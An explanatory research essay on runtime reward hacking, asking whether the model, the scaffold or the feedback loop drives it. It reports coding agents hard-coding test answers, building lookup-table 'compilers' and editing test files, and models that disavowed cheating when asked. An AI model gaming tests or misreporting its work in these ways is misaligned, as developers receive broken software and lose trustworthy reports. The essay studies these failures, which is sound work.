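# Where the optimizer is in runtime reward hacking: the model, the scaffold or the feedback loop

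## What is runtime reward hacking, and which parts of a system could be doing the optimizing?

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Researchers first studied it in training, where a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs score well. Runtime reward hacking happens when the model is already in use. Its weights, the numbers set in training, no longer change, but the score still rises without a matching improvement in the work. Since the learning algorithm has stopped running, it is not obvious what is raising the score.

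A simple example involves a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs. A developer gives the agent a description of the program she wants and a set of tests it can see, and tells it to make the tests pass. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. The agent writes a program that looks up each test's input in a table and prints the expected output. Every test passes, but the program doesn't work for any other input.

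*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger case of this. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was asked to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it produced looks up its input in the table and emits code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of a second set that the agent never saw. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also observed explicit hacking by Codex and by Anthropic's Claude Code, in an environment where agents could easily hard-code test cases or edit the testing files. However, when Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs their agents wrote, they found few deliberate exploits and many half-working programs.

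### The parts of the system

In this example, the test suite is the evaluator, the part that scores the output. Its pass rate is the proxy reward, and the true reward is what the developer wanted, a compiler that compiles C. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes evaluators as lossy compressions of what people want, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a test suite gives the same score to a compiler and to a table with the right entries.

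Experiments can't measure the true reward directly, so they need a substitute. Zhao and colleagues use held-out tests, which combine features that the visible tests check one at a time and add no requirement beyond the written specification. They measure hacking as Δ = s_val − s_test, the visible pass rate minus the held-out one. For the lookup table, Δ is 97 percentage points. A large gap can also have causes other than hacking. On a database task, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its separately written features could not work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, and it counts only confirmed cheating, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts,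 among other things, every edit to a test file, even when the submitted answer is right. Hack rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

The agent itself also comes apart. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, split an agent into five parts:

- the language model with its weights
- the system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every model call
- the tool-dispatch code, which reads the model's requests and carries them out
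- the answer extraction, which turns the model's response into a submission
- the grader, which computes the score

"Grader" and "evaluator" mean the same thing. The scaffold is the fixed code and text around the weights, and many authors call it a harness.

The compiler run had a second layer of scaffold around Codex, a tree-search program called AIDE. AIDE treats each complete codebase as a candidate, picks the most promising one by its visible score, and prompts the agent to draft, debug or improve code. Scaffold code also fills the context, which is the text the model can see when it produces its next output. Under AIDE, the agent's context contains the path from the starting code to the best candidate so far, but nothing from sibling branches.

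### One cycle of the loop

A cycle begins when the scaffold assembles a context from the system prompt, the task description and the visible tests. The model produces an output, such as a first attempt at the program. Tool code saves the file and runs the tests. The evaluator returns a result, such as "31 of 60 passed" or the text of one failing test. The scaffold adds the attempt and its result to the context, then calls the model again. The feedback loop is this path from the model's output to the evaluator's result and back into the model's input.

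*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at turn t as s_t = (o_0, a_0, ..., o_t), where o_0 is the problem statement, each a is a program the model wrote, and each later o is the test result that came back. In this set-up, only that list changes from turn to turn during use.

They then deliberately broke the evaluator by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that a correct program would fail both. In their example run, the model's first program was correct. It passed every valid test, visible and hidden, and failed only the two wrong ones. The scaffold returned one of those failures to the model, which rewrote its program to satisfy the wrong test. The new version failed most of the hidden tests. All six models they evaluated, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost accuracy over the turns. For most of the models, outright hard-coding was relatively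 rare. More often, the rewritten program solved a different problem, for which the wrong test's expected output was correct. It is debatable whether this counts as hacking, since a programmer who trusts a client's faulty test is making an honest mistake, but the proxy (passing the visible tests) still diverged from the task (writing a correct program).

Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when feedback accumulates in the context and shapes later outputs in this way. The term comes from *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, an early 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and three co-authors. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites it as concurrent work.

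### Hacking in training and hacking at runtime

A reward hack learned in training is stored in the model's weights. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, recounts an example from OpenAI. A reward model, a network that rates outputs, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models OpenAI trained with it learned to mention them. Such a model can keep doing so long after the reward model is switched off.

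*SimHack* (2026) tracks that process by recording H_t, the fraction of sampled runs that hack at training step t, and dates the onset to the first step at which H_t reaches one half. At runtime there are no training steps, so any increase in hacking frequency has to come from elsewhere, such as a larger pool of samples to choose from or more feedback in the context. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly describes parameters as fixed at inference, while outputs can still adapt through context and feedback.

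A reward hack can persist in a system even when the model's weights are fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system with automated prompt revision. One revision adopted the preferred vocabulary of a language-model judge, which raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is one developer's account of one system, but the mechanism is easy to follow. A revised prompt applies to every later input, so the hack persists much as a change in weights would, except that it is in a file people can read.

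Training also affects how much hacking happens at runtime. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, in their loop with the swapped tests and found 229 hacks. After further reinforcement learning on coding problems, the same model produced 855, and hard-coding alone rose from 73 to 435. A version whose training examples included wrong test results produced 85. GPT-5 did the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of the 50 cases they checked by hand. The weights were fixed during all of these runs, so a runtime hack can have causes in training even when the model isn't being updated.

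### Three candidate answers

Broadly defined, the optimizer is whatever makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It could be the model, the code that selects outputs or retries, or the model, scaffold, evaluator and environment acting together.

On the network answer, the trained weights do the optimizing, because training has left the model with a goal of scoring well, or a weaker tendency to do whatever makes a check pass. The scaffold provides the opportunity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, yet showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. This rules out simple confusion about the task but doesn't show a stored goal. Stronger evidence would be a hack that appears on the first attempt, before any score has come back, and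 persists when the model moves to another scaffold. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, provides some evidence of this kind. GPT-5.4's hack rate went from 50.9% in its native scaffold to 58.0% in a shared one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's went from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, the comparison covers only two models, and a null result doesn't rule out a modest scaffold effect.

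On the selection answer, the model may have almost no tendency to hack, and the code that picks among its outputs does the optimizing. The simplest case is best-of-N, in which the scaffold draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose that one attempt in 200 is a lookup table and that the table outscores everything else. The chance that the scaffold returns a table is 1 − (1 − p)^N with p = 0.005, which is about 39% for 100 draws and above 99% for 1,000, even though the model is unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selection on an imperfect proxy inevitably degrades performance, and Wahi points out that the optimizer need not represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping high scorers is enough. If selection is responsible, the hack rate should rise with N while the rate in single draws stays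 the same, and it should fall back when the scaffold picks at random. The compiler run partly fits this explanation. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but AIDE kept the lookup table because it passed 97% of the visible tests. However, selection can only keep what the model has written, and a program that precomputes its answers with GCC is hard to explain as chance.

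The coupled-system answer is that the optimizing happens as scores travel round the loop, and that neither the model nor the selecting code produces the hack alone. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, show this mechanism on ordinary tasks. They gave a fixed model a numerical reward after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and rewards in the context, and its responses improved as the context grew. With a flawed evaluator, the same process can make responses worse. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes how a filter that keeps high-scoring outputs in the history will preferentially keep exploits if the reward model is wrong, and how these then steer later outputs towards more exploits. An experimenter could test the coupled-system answer by withholding the scores or returning shuffled ones, with everything else unchanged.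 If the hacking stops, and neither single draws nor selection without feedback bring it back, the loop was necessary. The illustrated run in *COBALT* fits this answer, since the model's program was correct until a wrong result arrived. A defender of the network answer can reply that deference to test results is itself a tendency in the weights, and the drop from 855 hacks to 85 after retraining supports this reply.

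More than one of these answers can be true at once. In the compiler run, the model wrote the table, AIDE kept it, and the visible score guided both. Measuring how much each contributed would require experiments that vary one part at a time, and the results for a compiler may not apply to other tasks.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose a company ships the lookup-table compiler and a customer loses work because of it. If the tendency to hack is in the network, investigators should examine the weights and the training that shaped them, retraining is the natural remedy, and the model's developer should explain the failure. If AIDE's selection rule was responsible, searching the model's internals may reveal nothing, and a better-behaved model could fail under the same rule. Investigators should then inspect the short piece of code that implements the rule, and whoever chose to rank candidates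 by visible tests alone has to account for that choice. If the hack needs the whole loop, responsibility is harder to assign, because each supplier can show that its own component behaves well in isolation. The evidence is then in the record of what the scaffold put back into the context. The place to intervene may also differ from the place where the problem began. Chen and colleagues, for example, reduced the hacking by changing the weights, although a wrong test result in the context had triggered it.

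## What makes something an optimizer?

Whether the lookup table came from the network, AIDE's selection rule or the whole loop depends partly on the definition of "optimizer", and researchers have not agreed on one. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote one of the standard definitions, called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on the podcast AXRP (2021). Some definitions concern a system's internal workings, some its behaviour, and some how its behaviour would change in different circumstances.

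Three simple cases show where the definitions differ. In each, the model's weights are fixed, and the developer receives a program that passes the visible tests by looking up stored answers.

- **Best-of-N:** the scaffold returns the highest-scoring of N independent drafts, and the model never sees a score.
- **Single-pass hack:** the model writes the lookup table on its first attempt, and the scaffold returns it.
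- **Self-refinement loop:** the model rewrites its program after each test result, and the scaffold returns the last version after a fixed number of turns.

### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything when it labels a picture.

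Best-of-N fits this definition. Hubinger and colleagues describe chess and Go programs with hard-coded tree search as explicit optimizers, and best-of-N is a much cruder hard-coded search. The options are the N programs and the objective is the visible pass rate. The optimizer has to include the evaluator as well as the selection code, because the selection code only picks the largest number and the evaluator determines what that number measures. Supplying the options doesn't make the network an optimizer.

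A single-pass hack may or may not come from an optimizer. One network might consider several strategies, predict how many tests each would pass, and choose the table. Another might have learned in training that a table is likely to follow a list of inputs and expected outputs. Both would produce the same program, so a researcher would have to look for the search in the network's internal computation. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this is difficult, because interpretability methods are limited and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Many current models reason in text before they answer. If a model writes out several strategies and compares them, part of the search is in the context, where a person can read it.

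The self-refinement loop has an explicit objective, set by the evaluator, and produces a series of candidate programs, but the scaffold never compares them. The loop is a search only if the model uses the scores to write better programs, much as a learning algorithm uses measured error to choose its next weights. In that case, the model, the evaluator and the context that carries scores between them perform the search together.

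### Movement towards a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the "basin of attraction") towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. He doesn't assume that there is a separate optimizer.

His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites x with another modest positive number while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the program still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls, by contrast, come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one while they are rolling. The bottle cap also fails Flint's definition, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

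Some optimizing systems divide into a part that optimizes and a part it works on, such as a robot and the vase it moves. Flint says a growing tree doesn't divide this way. He also considers a person who is trying to make money and couldn't do so without a liver. He argues that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is a mistake, like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. If he is right, asking which part of a coding agent is the optimizer may have no answer either, even when the whole agent is clearly an optimizing system.

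An experimenter could apply this definition to the self-refinement loop by replacing the current program with a broken one. If the model repairs it in response to the next test result and the score recovers, the loop meets the definition. Flint also asks whether a tiny change can redirect a system towards a different target, a property he calls retargetability. The loop that Chen and colleagues studied seems to have this property, since swapping the expected outputs of two tests often led the model to a program for a different problem.

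Best-of-N can recover from damage only while it has draws left. If one attempt in 200 is a lookup table, as before, and someone deletes the best program with ten draws left, the chance of drawing another table is about 5%. A single-pass hack has no later step that could repair the damage, and Flint doesn't count a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an optimizing system. But a language model writes its output piece by piece, so an experimenter could corrupt a half-written table and see whether the model fixes it.

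A review posted beneath the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. Pandemics and runaway global warming would count as optimizing systems under this definition, but the reviewer thinks they pose very different risks from an agent that can steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer also points out that goals can usually be met to different degrees, whereas a state is either in the target set or outside it. A visible pass rate has this problem because someone has to decide whether 97% falls in the target set.

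### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every move affects what it can do next. The guidance system may steer by fixed formulas without searching, in which case Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't call it an optimizer. Demski wants to keep both senses of the word.

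Best-of-N is close to the simplest possible selection process. Demski's example of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, which he considers a weak optimizer because it runs only once. The effect of best-of-N is easy to measure by comparing the program it returns with one picked at random.

From the outside, a single-pass hack can only be control, because the model commits to one program. It is harder to measure how well the model steers in this case, because the measurement involves programs the model could have written but didn't. The network may still run a selection process internally, as a chess program does before each move.

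The self-refinement loop can be either selection or control, depending on what the agent can change. If the agent only rewrites its own program, the loop is much like selection, because a bad attempt does little harm and doesn't affect the score a later program would get. Once the agent edits a test file, it changes the scores of every later program and is then controlling its environment. Demski suspects that the distinction may be between two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, since a game-playing program makes sense under both descriptions.

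### Behaviour that a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Laurent Orseau and two co-authors turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives a probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing some goal, rather than "just a device". It assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random.

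MacDermott and colleagues developed their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, written as a probability for each choice, and U is the goal being tested. D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever directly influences it (such as the information available at the time), and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For each achievable level of success at U, Π_U contains the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so the measure covers imperfect as well as perfect pursuit of a goal. The difference between the two logarithms is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

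Their worked example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

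The same arithmetic works for the lookup table if we treat each attempt as a choice between a table and a genuine program, where the table scores higher on the visible tests. A model that writes a table once in 200 attempts has a MEG of −0.66, since it nearly always writes the lower-scoring program. If the scaffold draws 1,000 programs and returns the best, it returns a table 99.3% of the time, and MEG rises to +0.65, although the model is the same. A different model that wrote tables in 99.3% of its single attempts would also get +0.65, so an analyst can't use MEG to tell whether the network or the scaffold is responsible for the hacking without measuring the drafts and the returned program separately.

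One observed single-pass hack therefore establishes very little, because MEG depends on how often the model would repeat it. In a self-refinement loop, MEG adds up over the decisions. Ten choices between two options can give a MEG of up to 6.9, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret the higher maximum as more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

### Changing the scorer

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise Orseau's definition because it considers only what a system actually does. Their counterexample is a rock that happens to be the right size to stop the water in a pipe, but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

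They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left finds it 30% of the time. Now suppose the experimenter reverses the odds and the mouse learns this, for instance through repeated trials. If the mouse is an agent, it will start choosing left.

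A thermostat fails the test. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They treat a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen in the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. A deployed language model's weights are frozen too, but the model can read about a change, and the same weights can produce different behaviour in a different context. Frozen weights alone therefore don't rule out the network answer.

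To apply the test to the running example, suppose the developer changes the evaluator so that any program with a table of stored answers scores zero, while genuine programs still receive their pass rate. We can then ask which part behaves differently and how information about the change reached it.

In best-of-N, the returned program changes immediately. The scaffold now returns the best genuine program among the N, while the drafts are no different from before, because nothing about the evaluator reaches the model. The information reached the selection code through the scores, so the selection code and evaluator adapted. They adapt only narrowly, because if the developer wanted the lowest-scoring program, the code would still return the highest, much like the thermostat with the altered heater.

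With a single-pass hack, the model writes the same table after a silent change to the evaluator. The developer could instead describe the new rule in the prompt. If the model then writes a real compiler, the network has adapted, using information from the context. She should also try an irrelevant message of similar length, since any change to a prompt can alter the output. Even a clear difference between the two would leave the model's aim uncertain, because it may have stopped writing tables to follow the developer's evident wishes rather than to pursue the score. Announcing a rule that rewards something she obviously doesn't want would help to separate these explanations. If the developer instead retrains the model against the new evaluator, the training process has adapted, and the information reaches the model through its weights.

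In the self-refinement loop, even an unannounced change to the evaluator can affect the model's behavior. The model submits its table, the evaluator returns a zero, the scaffold adds the zero to the context, and the model tries something else. To test whether the returned score caused the model to adapt, an experimenter could keep the new evaluator but show the model the old scores. If the model then keeps its table, the adaptation depended on the returned score.

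It is debatable whether the loop has changed its policy in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The network computes the same function from contexts to outputs throughout, and only the context changes. Their formal version distinguishes changes that persist across trials, which a system can learn about, from changes made after its policy is fixed. The loop adapts its policy if each turn counts as a trial, but if the whole run counts as one trial, the policy stays the same and the model has only responded to an observation.

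Applied to the three cases, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Best-of-N | Single-pass hack | Self-refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Yes: the selection code with its evaluator | Unknown without looking inside the network | Yes, if the model uses the scores to find better programs |
| Movement towards a target | Weakly, while draws remain | No, unless the model repairs its own partial output | Yes, if the run recovers from damage; there may be no separate optimizer |
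| Selection or control | Selection, in a single round | Control, possibly with selection inside | Selection, or control if the agent can alter later scores |
| Prediction from a goal | Yes, if N is large enough | Yes, if the model hacks reliably across runs | Yes, if the score predicts its choices over the turns |
| Adaptation to changed effects | Yes: the returned program changes but the drafts don't | Only if the model learns of the change and responds | Yes, through the context, if each turn counts as a trial |

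The definitions differ most on the single-pass hack. Under all of them, best-of-N optimizes at least weakly, even though the network it samples from may have almost no tendency to hack.

### Is goal-directedness in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. In their view, a number like MEG expresses only how well a formal model fits the system someone has chosen to describe with it.

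One of their examples is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't tell a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero whenever a system can't affect the goal in question. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest value any behaviour could get in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This seems right, but it is a limitation of the grid more than of the measure. Similarly, an evaluator that gave every program full marks wouldn't show whether a coding agent was pursuing its score, and the remedy would be a different evaluator.

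In another example, two mice choose at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision depends on the other, so a causal graph of the situation contains a cycle, and the probabilities no longer break down into a simple chain. The analyst has to use game theory and decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The self-refinement loop has no such cycle, because each program comes before its score and each score comes before the next program. The same difficulty arises if a system contains several parts that adapt to each other, such as a coding model and a second model that rewrites its prompts. The analyst then has to choose whose goal to measure, and different choices may give different results.

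Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Similarly, an agent that hard-codes test answers might be trying to pass these particular tests, get a high score from any evaluator, or please a developer who asked for passing tests, and its behaviour fits all three goals.

They don't think examining a system's internals solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about language models, since researchers looking for goals usually examine a network's activations as it runs, not its raw weights.

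The best reply draws on the causal definition. Two descriptions can fit everything a system has done so far but lead to different predictions about what it will do after a change. Suppose one researcher explains the hacks observed so far by saying that the model pursues whatever the evaluator rewards, and another explains them equally well by saying that it writes a table whenever it sees expected outputs. If someone then tells the model that tables score zero, the first researcher expects it to stop writing them and the second expects another table. The result can show that a researcher's prediction was wrong, whichever formal model that researcher prefers.

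Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it to reach a goal square in a grid. A model aiming for that square should do equally well when the grid is rotated or reflected, and they found no significant difference in performance. They then added a key that opened nothing. A system aiming only for the goal square would have no reason to go near the key, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The description "it is trying to reach the goal square" therefore predicted the model's behaviour well in the first experiment but missed its movement towards the key in the second. These results come from one fairly small model on a simple task, but they show that a description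 of a goal can fail a test.

This reply still leaves the analyst with some choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice, as long as researchers are open about their modelling assumptions. The choice of what to record is one of these assumptions. In best-of-N, an analyst who records only the returned programs will see the system adapt to a new evaluator, while one who also records the drafts will see that the model did not adapt.

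## Can the surrounding code hack a reward when the model is not trying to?

Code that keeps high-scoring outputs can hack a reward even when the model produces those outputs by accident, because runtime reward hacking only requires the score to rise without a matching improvement in the work. The clearest evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, where the code keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs and the model never sees a score, so it can't respond to one. Code that rewrites prompts or evolves programs also selects by score, but a model usually proposes the changes, so it is harder to rule out that the model was aiming for the score.

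### How best-of-N finds a rare exploit

In best-of-N, the model answers the same prompt N times independently, and the scaffold returns the output the evaluator scores highest, breaking ties at random.

Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of the model's outputs and always outscores honest answers. If the scaffold samples N outputs and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N. This is about 9.5% for 100 samples and 63% for 1,000. The model is the same in both cases, and a developer who read ten of its outputs would have a 99% chance of seeing no exploit.

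Selection amplifies an exploit when the exploit outscores honest answers. If half of the honest answers also got full marks, the scaffold would choose at random among the top scorers and return the exploit at most 0.2% of the time, however large N was. In the compiler run, the lookup table did outscore the genuine compiler on the visible tests.

The same reasoning works for any evaluator if we describe each output by its score quantile u, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The quantile of the returned output therefore has density N u^(N−1), so returned outputs concentrate near the top of the ranking as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 draws, nearly half of the returned outputs come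 from the top 1% of scores. An evaluator could be accurate on the other 99% of outputs, and do very well in an ordinary accuracy test, while its errors in the top 1% ruined nearly half of what the system returned.

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the outputs at quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

V(N) is the average of Q over all quantiles, weighted by how often best-of-N returns an output from each. The evaluator's scores affect V(N) only through how they rank the outputs. An evaluator that adds ten points to every score is miscalibrated but still selects the same outputs.

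Suppose the score is a good guide everywhere except at the exploit. An honest answer at quantile u is correct with probability u, while the exploit occupies the top 0.1% and is never correct. The formula then gives V(N) = N/(N+1) × 0.999^(N+1). A single draw is correct about 50% of the time. The success rate rises to 93.8% at N = 31, then falls to 89.5% at N = 100 and 36.7% at N = 1,000, because extra draws at first mostly turn up better honest answers but later mostly raise the chance of finding the exploit.

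An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, so its effect depends on Q near the quantile 1 − 1/N. Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q, so more draws can't do harm unless Q falls somewhere. They also prove that errors in the top fraction δ of outputs have little effect until N is around 1/δ. A developer who sees steady improvement up to 30 draws has therefore learned little about what will happen at 1,000.

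### How far selection can move a system

Another formula bounds how much best-of-N can change a system's behaviour. It measures the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence compares the probability that the scaffold returns an output with the probability that the model writes that output in one draw. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the outputs the scaffold returns. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that this divergence is at most log N − (N−1)/N for best-of-N.

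At N = 1,000 this limit is 5.9. It grows slowly with N because no output can become more than N times as likely as it was. But the exploit in the example becomes 632 times as likely, enough to take it from negligible to dominant.

A small divergence isn't necessarily safe, either, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator overrates. One method diverges from the starting distribution by 0.28 but reduces the average overestimate, because it shifts probability away from the overrated output. Another diverges by only 0.013 but raises the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40.

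### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al.) defines this rise and fall for any selection method with a strength setting θ, such as N. Raising θ must increase both the average proxy reward and the divergence from the model's own outputs. Hacking occurs if there is a setting θ† beyond which the true reward is lower than at θ†, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. θ† is called the hacking threshold, and it is 31 draws in the example above.

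The true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the first extra draw, or fall and then recover. Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem that allows only these three patterns and hacking for any bounded true reward, but it seems to need an extra condition. If an evaluator is right about the top 0.01% of outputs but badly wrong about the ones just below them, the true reward can rise, fall and rise again as N grows. Stopping at the first decline is therefore sensible but not always best.

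### Which scoring errors make extra draws harmful

Whether a threshold exists depends on how quickly the evaluator's errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues model each score as the true reward plus a random error, with limits on how good or bad an output can be. An extremely high score could then come from a very good output or a very large error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a high score is more likely to come from a good output, and V keeps rising. Large errors are less rare under a Laplace distribution, and V levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, an extreme score carries almost no information about quality, and V eventually falls back to the average for a single random draw. This fall can come very late. In simulations with up to 512 draws, V clearly declined with the heaviest-tailed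 errors but was still rising at 512 with a milder t distribution, even though the theory implies that it must eventually decline there too.

These results assume that the evaluator's errors are about the same size for good and bad outputs. If the errors are largest for bad outputs, best-of-N can do worse than a random pick, even when the errors are normally distributed. This happened in one simulation even though the evaluator ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. A test suite has the same weakness if it scores genuine attempts fairly but gives a lookup table nearly full marks, because its largest errors are on worthless programs.

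Gui and colleagues then looked for the problem in real reward models. They used public collections of 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models on five tasks and scored by 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six combinations, all on the Python programming benchmark MBPP+, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, extra draws lowered correctness from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

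Failures of this kind therefore seem rare, at least with 32 draws. With so few draws, an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs would turn up only about 3% of the time. All six failures were in code, which is worrying for coding agents, though these evaluators were learned reward models and not test suites.

In another experiment, Gui and colleagues changed only what the evaluator was given. A model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and a reward model called Tulu scored the same answers in several formats. When Tulu was given each question with its answer, correctness showed no statistically reliable decline as the number of draws grew. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at four draws and was 6 points lower at 256. The model that wrote the answers can't explain the difference, because the answers were identical. The cause may have been the change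 of format rather than the missing question, because hiding the question while keeping the usual format produced no reliable decline.

### An experiment with robot-control models

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the best-scoring one. The robot was also simulated, so the researchers could put errors into the scoring simulator without changing the environment the robot acted in. In one condition, they added random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the others, the arm in the scoring simulator responded too strongly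 or too weakly.

The model could hardly have been aiming to exploit these errors, because the researchers added them to a simulator whose scores it never received. Selecting among the candidate movements still exploited them. In a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the selected movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a task of handing over a soda, the robot's completion rate fell from 50% to 10%.

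Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 task cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with a flawed scorer and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Selecting on the flawed score therefore helped slightly on average, although it did serious harm in particular tasks.

The robot's next camera image depends on the movement it has just made, so these runs contain a feedback loop. In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues removed the loop by saving 75 candidate movements at each decision, then selecting from only the first few or from all of them. They considered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The selected movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more movements that looked safe and scored well only because the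 simulator was wrong.

### Sample caps and soft selection

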